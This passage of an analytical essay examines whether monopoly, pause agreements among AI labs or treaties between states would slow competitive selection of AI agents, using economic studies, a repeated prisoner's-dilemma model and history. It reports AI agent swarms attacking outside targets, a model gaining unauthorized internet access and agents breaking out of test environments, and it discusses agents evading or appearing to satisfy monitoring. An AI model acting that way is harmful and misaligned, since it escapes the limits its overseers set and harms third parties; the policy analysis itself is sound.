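*Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity* (Galdón-Sánchez and Schmitz, 2002) provides a rough control by comparing ore producers around the Atlantic, where steel production fell by about a third, with those around the Pacific, where it barely fell. Most of the Atlantic producers doubled their labour productivity, while the Pacific producers gained little. Robe River in Australia was an exception. New managers there ended restrictive work practices without any comparable crisis, and reported getting enough extra production from their existing equipment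 to put off moving to a new site. A change of management can evidently end slack even without pressure from competitors.

While the slack lasted, some of it went to people who valued it. The mining towns collected a tax worth about 10% of a mine's value, and union members had unusually good jobs. Greenwood and Weiss (2013) model the case in *Mining Surplus* and also describe a surplus that businesses and unions divided. But nobody benefited from idle machines. Schmitz calls this waste "money being flushed down the toilet", and suggests that the groups could not agree on how to share the gains from better rules, or could not trust one another to honour a deal.

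### Owners as a second source of pressure

Investors, as well as rivals, can punish a wasteful manager, because an investor can buy the company and replace the manager. Between 1985 and 1991, American states passed 30 laws that made such hostile takeovers harder. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, used these laws to test which firms would slacken. They measured competition by the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and 0.25 for four firms of equal size.

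In the most concentrated fifth of industries, return on assets fell by 1.5 percentage points after the laws passed, a large drop given that the average across all firms was about 7.4%. In the least concentrated fifth, it fell by only 0.1 points. Wages, overheads and input costs rose only in industries with weak competition. Giroud and Mueller also cite a 2007 study by Bloom and Van Reenen, which found that bad management practices were more common where competition was weak.

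These results suggest that monopolies face more pressure than Hicks supposed. Firms in concentrated industries became less efficient once the threat of takeover by investors receded. An AI company without rivals but with demanding shareholders might therefore have little room for inefficiency. The theory is also less settled than the data suggest. Giroud and Mueller note that one early model showed competition reducing slack, and another soon showed that the result could easily be reversed.

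The managers who gained more freedom made no more acquisitions than before and spent no more on new plant. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied the same laws with data on individual factories. They found that managers paid their workers more, particularly the white-collar ones, closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, and that productivity fell.

### The Bell System

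Before 1984, the Bell System in the United States, which AT&T controlled, was much closer to a true monopoly. It had more than 85% of local telephone service, about 85% of long-distance service and 82% of the telephone equipment market, and it employed a million people. State regulators oversaw its local services, and the Federal Communications Commission oversaw its long-distance services.

This arrangement supported Bell Laboratories, whose researchers produced the transistor, the solar cell, the communications satellite and the Unix operating system. Work there earned nine Nobel Prizes. Anyone who hopes that an AI monopolist would use its freedom from competition for something worthwhile can point to this record, since a phone company that had to compete for customers every quarter would have had less reason to fund research that might take decades to pay off.

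But Bell still faced pressure from regulators and competitors. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, explain that limits on local telephone rates may have given Bell a motive to seek profits in its less regulated businesses. Competitors complained through the 1960s and 1970s that it was using its local networks to shut them out of long-distance service and equipment. Regulators spent decades trying to open these markets without breaking up the company, and the settlement of an antitrust suit begun in 1949 had already forced Bell to license its existing patents for free.

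In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T, alleging that Bell had refused to connect rival long-distance carriers and other firms' equipment to its local networks, and that its local companies bought most of their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer, Western Electric. AT&T settled in 1982 and gave up the local companies on 1 January 1984, after which they could buy from any supplier. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of firms making telephone and telegraph apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

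Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that Bell's patenting fell by about 24% but that it produced as many important patents as before, although many observers had feared for its research. Total American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19% relative to similar technologies that Bell had not worked in. The range of technical approaches that inventors explored also widened, by about 9% on the paper's measure. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, but research spending rose as well.

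The Bell case partly supports the argument that a monopoly would escape competitive pressure. Western Electric's products did not have to compete for every sale, so for many years selection among telephone equipment was weaker than it would have been in an open market. But Bell had to keep rivals out to preserve this protection, and the effort ended in its break-up. The greater variety after 1984 also fits the earlier point that a single selector may produce more uniform agents than many selectors.

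### Pressure on an AI monopolist

An AI company without rivals could still make more money from a better agent. If a relentless agent finished more tasks, customers would use it more and pay more for it. A monopoly would let the company forgo that money, but investors who had paid for its data centres would have reason to object. A founder with firm control of the company could ignore them, at least while the company could pay its bills without raising more money.

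A company with a monopoly in one country would still face competition from abroad, as Minnesota's iron mines did from Brazil's, and software is cheaper to move across borders than iron ore. New domestic competitors might be easier to handle. The company could buy them, refuse to let their agents work with its own, or cut prices until they gave up. None of these methods requires more relentless agents, but a company that relied on its agents to plan and carry them out might well prefer agents that were good at winning.

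Inside a monopoly company, teams would still compete for computers, staff and promotion, and managers would still need a way to choose between the teams' agents. Benchmark scores are convenient for this, and training would still reward high scores too. Suppose that of the 5% advantage for maximizers in the earlier example, 3 points came from customers choosing between companies and 2 from choices inside the company. A monopoly would remove only the 3 points, so maximizers would take about 220 monthly rounds to go from 10% of the population to 90%, which is more than 18 years instead of seven and a half. This split is invented, and nobody has measured the real one, so a monopoly could matter far more than this or hardly at all.

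### Safer agents or plain waste

A monopolist has more reason to spend on safety than a firm in a crowded market. It can delay a release for six months of testing without losing ground to a competitor. It also has more to lose from a disaster, since customers and governments would have only one company to blame and its whole market would be at stake. In a crowded market, a firm that spends on safety can still have its reputation ruined by a careless competitor.

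The historical cases are less encouraging about where the money would go. In Minnesota the surplus went chiefly to groups with the power to demand a share, such as the towns and the union, and some of it benefited no one. The managers Giroud and Mueller studied let wages and supplier bills rise to avoid the effort of haggling. Nobody in these cases was trying to make a dangerous product safer, so the cases can't show that a monopolist would refuse to. They do suggest that safety would need a strong advocate inside the company, or a regulator outside it, to compete with others who wanted the money.

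Oversight could even get worse if a monopoly's managers prefer an easy life. Checking an agent's work and arguing with suppliers are both tedious, and a comfortable manager could hand both jobs to a capable agent. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies into delegating more to AI, but laziness might lead a monopolist to do the same.

More hopefully, a monopoly might slow selection even if nobody cared about safety. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that sheltered managers kept old factories open and built fewer new ones. If an AI monopolist likewise seldom replaced its agents, there would be fewer rounds of selection each year. This would slow the spread of maximizers and every other kind of agent, but it would also keep existing maximizers in use for longer.

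A monopoly seems more likely to weaken selection than to suspend it, and the Bell and iron ore cases both support this. Whether weaker selection would produce safer agents seems to depend on who controlled the company, but the evidence for this is much thinner because neither case involved a product that might act against its owner.

### The market at the end of 2026

No AI company is close to having a monopoly like Bell's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer models at or near the frontier, so a customer who finds one company's agent too timid can try another's. Even within the United States, two of the three would have to fail, merge with the third or fall far behind before one company had a monopoly. The three could instead try to hold back together, though antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to.

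Models with public weights would remain even under a monopoly. The best of them come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading closed models. A monopolist could not buy up every copy or raise the price of copies already on people's computers. Anyone could also train these models further to be more relentless.

An AI monopolist's lead over these models would protect it from competition, as freight costs protected the Great Lakes mines. It could sell agents that were somewhat less useful than its best, but if they were worse than these models, customers could get something better for little more than the cost of running it. At present, the company could sell agents that were at most a few months behind its best. A much longer lead would let it hold back more, and a company so far ahead that neither rivals nor states could challenge it would be closer to a government than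 to a monopoly.

The leading companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. A monopolist could keep its best agents for internal use, offer the public weaker ones, and release something stronger whenever a rival came close to catching up. Selection among its most capable agents would continue where customers couldn't see it.

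## Agreements among AI companies to slow down

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could gain some of a monopolist's freedom from competition by agreeing to limit how ruthless their agents are. A customer who wanted a more ruthless agent would then have to use a weaker model from another company. But each of the three could make money by secretly breaking the agreement, and the agreement itself might be illegal under American law.

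### When holding back pays

Game theorists call this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies each choose whether to hold back or race. The best outcome for either company is to race while the other holds back, and the worst is to hold back while the other races. Both would rather hold back together than race together. But each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the idea to the leading AI companies.

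The companies can do better if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until it discovers that the other has defected, or broken the shared restraint to get ahead, and then races forever. A defector gets T in each of the k rounds before its rival notices, and P in every round after that. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much to a company as the same payoff now, where δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

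Holding back forever is then worth R/(1 − δ), and defecting is worth (T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ)/(1 − δ). Setting the first at least as high as the second gives the condition for restraint to last:

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Restraint then holds when δ is at least 0.5 if the rival notices a defection after one round. If the rival takes three rounds to notice, δ³ has to reach 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.79. A company with a δ of 0.7 would value permanent restraint at 10. Defecting would be worth only 7.3 to it if the rival noticed after one round, so it would keep the agreement. It would break the same agreement if the rival took three rounds to notice, because defecting would then be worth 12.1.

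The payoffs matter too, as these minimum values of δ show:

| Payoffs | Noticed after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Defecting pays more (T = 9) | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Mutual racing is a disaster (P = −5) | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.87 |

If a round lasts a month, ordinary impatience hardly affects the result. Even a company that discounted the future by 20% a year would have a monthly δ of about 0.98. The bigger problem is that the game might end. If there is a 10% chance each month that somebody gets too far ahead to care about retaliation, δ can't be higher than 0.9. AI that speeds up AI development makes this more likely and also raises T. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles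 roughly every four months. At that rate, a company that cheated for three months while its rivals stood still would have agents that could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as theirs could.

Fear of a disaster helps an agreement hold, up to a point, because it gives the companies more to lose if the agreement collapses. But if a company would rather be left behind than race, its threat to race if a rival cheats is a bluff, and a rival that realizes this can cheat without facing retaliation. Agreement is also harder because, as Felstead describes, each laboratory may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that the world would be safer if it kept going and won.

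### From a dropped promise to a shared proposal

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November the organizers of a statement calling the company unsafe criticized it for this, The Next Web reported. In the model, a company that promises to hold back regardless of what its rivals do chooses to accept S, so it isn't surprising that such a promise didn't last.

By June, Anthropic's position was closer to the conditional strategy above. In an essay that Felstead quotes, its research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check one another. They would also have to agree on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Felstead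 contrasts this with the 2023 open letter that asked every laboratory to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). The signers included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signers asked for the means to slow down later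 but did not promise to slow down themselves. Axios reported that they acknowledged no single laboratory could realistically do so alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

OpenAI then slowed down alone, pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On 18 August, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might cross the company's own threshold for critical hacking ability.

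OpenAI's pause is weak evidence that it would hold back as part of an agreement. A company whose agents break out of their test environment has its own reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits and stolen secrets. The pause may therefore not be a counterexample to the prisoner's dilemma.

Altman did want a bargain, however. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that at a staff meeting Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. The next morning Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, brought the idea to a wider public in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought that a more capable swarm that behaved as badly as OpenAI's might take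 over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access so they could check its practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

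In the model, the evaluators serve to reduce k. A rival that judged only by released products might take many months to discover that a company had cheated, while an evaluator working inside the company might notice in weeks. Evaluators could also make the companies less suspicious of one another, an effect the formula leaves out.

The endorsements came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published at 10 a.m. in Washington, and about an hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and added that the details needed working through.

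None of the four named a limit, a date or a penalty. Without those, a company can't tell whether a rival has defected, so it can't use the threat of retaliation that sustains cooperation in a repeated game.

### The antitrust problem

Six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, accusing them of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly (*Buist v. Anthropic*). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

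The plaintiffs allege that the companies arranged the slowdown among themselves and so made subscriptions less valuable. They neither claim that the safety worries are fake nor object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but Felstead explains that they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements among competitors to limit output. A court might well put a joint pause in that category, because it is an agreement among competitors not to develop or release products.

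Even if a court weighed benefits against harms, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. Felstead cites a case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient with AI companies, because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not their customers.

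The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends heavily on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a laboratory stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that the others stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions of this scheme. The risk is low if each laboratory decides for itself under public pressure, because there is no agreement, and high if they all sign a formal one. If each instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still reduces another's output.

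The features that make an agreement more likely to last also make it easier to prosecute. In the repeated game, the companies need a clear limit, quick detection of cheating and a known response to it. Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify, verification (the means by which the parties check on one another) and consequences for defection would also prove that an illegal agreement existed.

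By that standard the September endorsements look fairly safe, since three executives were endorsing an essay by a fourth. The plaintiffs have better evidence from the following days. Amodei had written that the companies would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. In the complaint, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk, and their decision to go ahead as a sign of intent. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the companies agreed on speed, because they could have worked together on safety without doing so.

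On 20 September, two days after the filing, the case was still at the complaint stage. The plaintiffs said that no waiver existed, that Congress had passed no exemption and that no agency had ordered the companies to slow down. Such class actions often take many months to reach a first ruling, so the suit may influence the companies' lawyers long before it sets any legal precedent.

A federal promise of leniency would give companies only limited protection. State attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy, as Felstead notes, and neither do private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*. New guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could make courts more sympathetic, but the cleanest remedy would be a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The statute would also make the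 agreement unnecessary and carry better penalties.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

On 29 September President Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and vaguely mentions possible future laws. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only a start. It was closer to the first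 of Amodei's steps than to the second, since companies can audit one another's safety without any of them slowing down.

In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more specific proposal for "common limits" based partly on a measure called pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI argues that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind, but that one that knows its rivals face the same rules can plan around those rules (summarized in ai-today.org, 2026, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*). OpenAI did not decide what the first threshold would be or how a company could pass it.

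In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with five elements, including embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". This is consistent with his September essay, which distinguished pacing from halting, but differs from the conditional pause Anthropic offered in June. His move toward legislation makes sense if a voluntary speed limit still carried the legal risk Felstead had described.

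### China, capture and who sets the pace

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, argued the day the essay was published that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Berkowitz agreed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei had already conceded much of this, writing that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, and that slowing down more would create a serious risk to national security.

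Amodei hoped that slowing down might give "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. But the best Chinese models with public weights are only some months behind the leading American ones. If that gap is a fair measure of the American lead, then on Amodei's own terms a pact among American companies could not provide even one extra year. The rest of the time would have to come from an understanding with China or from measures that hold China back.

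Amodei favours both, and wants to keep export controls while negotiating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to allow for reasonable precautions. That is probably right for precautions that delay development by weeks, but harder to accept for a slowdown of a year or more.

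Sacks also suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". The companies partly met the challenge. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI stopped training for eleven days, which it said hurt its competitive position. But a company can safely take such steps only on its own, because coordinating them with another company would give the plaintiffs in *Buist* more evidence.

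The details of Amodei's legislative proposal also count against the suspicion that his company wants regulation to protect itself. Mowshowitz quotes him as opposing broad federal preemption, which would prevent states from passing stricter laws, and as wanting companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even when they follow the rules. A company seeking protection would have asked for the opposite. Still, a large company can benefit from rules that smaller ones can't afford to comply with.

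Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who would oversee the slowdown. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed slowing down, and it was preparing to go public. A pact that froze every company's position would benefit Anthropic by preserving its lead.

The model supports this objection. The example gave both companies the same payoffs, but for a company in second place, R is lower, since holding back means staying second, and T may be higher. If its R were 2 instead of 3, the right-hand side of the condition would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, making the condition harder to meet. The leader might therefore keep a pact that the runner-up would break, unless the pact gave the runner-up something in return.

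### Whether anything slowed

The releases of autumn 2026 don't show an obvious slowdown. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the research group Epoch AI.

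OpenAI had described Astra as an upcoming model on 18 August, so the record rose by five points in less than twelve weeks. Epoch AI had put the usual rate at about 14 points a year, or about three points over twelve weeks. Two models are too few to show a trend, but this faster-than-usual rise gives no sign that the September pledges had an immediate effect.

OpenAI is a partial exception. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported, and OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. A shortage of computing power was also holding OpenAI back. Siddiqui reported the shortage in September and said the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or computing power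 was the decisive reason for a late release.

METR took an unusually close look at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. METR warned that much of its evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

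Those redactions are a small example of why verification is hard among competitors. The evidence that would reassure a rival often contains information the rival could use.

These events do not prove that the pledges failed. Companies had begun work on the autumn's models before September, so a slowdown might not appear until 2027. Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, so fast progress does little to refute his version of pacing. The companies had not agreed on a limit, so none of them broke one, and the episode did not test whether a pact would last under the conditions of the repeated game.

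Better evidence may come from inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents doing it, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pace. If several companies published them, a slowdown would be visible before the next release.

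### Pace and direction

If a pact succeeded and everyone developed new agents at half the speed, maximizers with the 5% advantage from the earlier example would need 15 years instead of seven and a half to go from 10% of the population to 90%. The agents would be just as unified at the end. In terms of the Price equation, the pact would lengthen the rounds without changing the covariance between coherence and fitness in each round.

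The extra time could change the outcome if people used it to change what they select for. Amodei says that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too simple to teach anyone much about alignment, but he describes today's models as a gold mine of insight into what can go wrong. If researchers used an extra year to find out how single-minded agents arise, and companies then stopped copying them, the slowdown would matter a great deal, though only because it gave them time to make those changes.

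A limit on the pace of AI development can also change its direction by accident, because companies put their effort into whatever the limit leaves out. Limits based on pretraining loss could have this effect. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's proposal but saw three drawbacks in basing limits on loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarizes them: loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, companies can shift the number by changing how they train or evaluate a model, and limits based on loss could push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

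In the report's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 against o3's 149, although it had a lower loss, which should have made it more capable. A company under a loss cap could therefore keep making much more capable agents by training them more intensively to complete tasks.

If coherence helps agents complete tasks, such a cap would strengthen selection for it, and could do so even while the official measure of progress did not change. Whether coherence does help is less certain. According to shard theory, more reinforcement learning would build more situation-dependent drives, which might make an agent more capable but no more unified. Either way, the cap's effect on direction would depend on how companies trained their models under it, which the cap would not control.

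Other proposals aim more deliberately at the direction of selection. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI also wants the first shared check to cover how well people can monitor a model. Anthropic would combine several measures, including a model's ability to evade monitoring. If every company had to stop work on models that were hard to monitor, those models would leave fewer successors, and the covariance between evasiveness and fitness would turn negative.

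A rule against evasive agents might do nothing about maximizers. An agent that pursued one goal without limit could be very easy to monitor if it openly wrote down each step of its plan, while an agent with many conflicting drives might be harder to read. The rule could therefore favour coherent agents, at least until their plans became alarming enough for somebody to stop them. It could also favour agents that merely appear easy to monitor, which is the usual risk when test results determine which agents are copied.

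The effect of an agreement also depends heavily on which activities the companies agree to slow. An agreement only to space out releases would let selection inside each company continue and, by Frank's analysis, make it matter more relative to selection by customers. By contrast, OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September stopped training and evaluation, and with them the fastest rounds of selection.

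## Treaties between states

A treaty could avoid two of the problems that weakened the companies' pact. It could include China, and companies that slowed down to obey a law would not risk an antitrust suit. But no court can force a powerful state to keep its promises, and states are better than companies at hiding what they do.

A treaty could also restrain states themselves, which a pact between companies would not. States act as selectors when they fund some laboratories and not others, and when they choose agents for their armies. The commanders Hendrycks describes would have no reason to risk losing control of their AI systems if they could be sure the enemy was holding back too.

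Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes three possible ways to avoid an "evolutionary future": strong coordination among separate states, a world government, and a lasting advantage for defence over attack. An evolutionary future is one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen.

### Why rational states fail to agree

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) tries to explain why they sometimes fight anyway.

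Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. The stronger one would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each side. The stronger country can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and the weaker one 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war.

Private information can stop two countries from finding a split that both prefer to fighting. Each country knows more than its rival about its own weapons and its willingness to fight, and each gains by exaggerating them. If the stronger country truthfully says that it would win 60% of the time, the weaker one may think it is bluffing and offer only 45% of what is in dispute. The stronger country would then do better by fighting.

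Even if the two countries agree about the odds, neither can commit to how it will act later. Suppose they settle on 60 for the stronger country and 40 for the weaker, and the new territory raises the stronger country's chance of winning the next war to 75%. The weaker country could then expect only 25 − 10 = 15 from a war, so the stronger country could demand everything except 15. It may promise not to, but nobody can enforce the promise. The weaker country does better to fight now, when it can expect 30.

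In a race for advanced AI, a government can't easily see how far a rival's secret projects have progressed, and a state that gets far enough ahead may no longer need to keep its promises. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that these two obstacles, especially the second, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence.

Only one state can be first, but states could still agree to share whatever the winner builds, or draw lots for who goes ahead. The hard part would be getting the winner to share or the loser to accept the draw. Powell (2006) argues, for this kind of reason, that disputes over indivisible prizes are commitment problems.

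### What new technology could change

Assadi describes several inventions that might help. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. A good enough version might let a government prove that a data centre had stayed under a limit without showing the models inside it. Reliable lie detectors, if anyone invents them, would let leaders show that they meant what they said.

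Countries could address the commitment problem by placing large sums in escrow, which they would forfeit if they broke the agreement. They might also build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement autonomously. But a deposit deters cheating only if it is worth more than what the cheating country would gain. A government that expected superintelligence to settle the balance of power permanently would willingly forfeit any sum it could afford to deposit.

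Rivals would also have to trust a machine they had built together. Assadi recounts a 2015 contest in which programmers had to rig the software for an imaginary nuclear inspection without expert reviewers noticing. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead. A state using it could have received credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to cooperate easily, because they could read one another's code and modify themselves to keep their promises. Assadi points out that systems built like today's might find their own networks about as hard to read and change as people find their own brains. Technology may help deception more than transparency, and nobody has good grounds for confidence either way.

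### Battleships

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end a race in capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of these ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries agreed to build almost none for ten years. They also had to scrap dozens of ships listed by name in the treaty.

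Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegates and knew they had permission to settle for 60%. The Americans held out and got 60%. Access to Japan's private information made the deal easier to reach, but the Japanese navy was still unhappy with it.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, but the five powers exchanged details of the ships they scrapped and built. Foreign attachés could also watch the shipyards, where a battleship took years to build. The limits on battleships held for more than a decade.

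Meanwhile the rivalry moved to smaller ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have, so all five navies began building cruisers as close to those limits as possible. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a cap. Britain, the United States and Japan accepted one in London in 1930, but France and Italy did not. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers also weighed well over 10,000 tons, despite what their governments reported. The United States and Japan converted some unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed, and carriers mattered more than battleships in the Second World War.

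In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. By then the officers who considered the 60% ratio an insult had won the argument in Tokyo. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the old limit allowed. The treaty could not bind a government that no longer wanted it. Better inspections would not have saved it, since Japan left openly.

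### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty allows a laboratory to grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, although the laboratory might use the same equipment for both.

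The convention has no inspections. A country that suspected another of violating it could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the convention but expanded its weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

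In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989, fourteen years after the convention came into force.

The secrecy also prevented honest countries from proving that they were complying. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still making them.

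In 1995 governments began negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment out of a similar worry about what rivals could learn.

### The ozone layer

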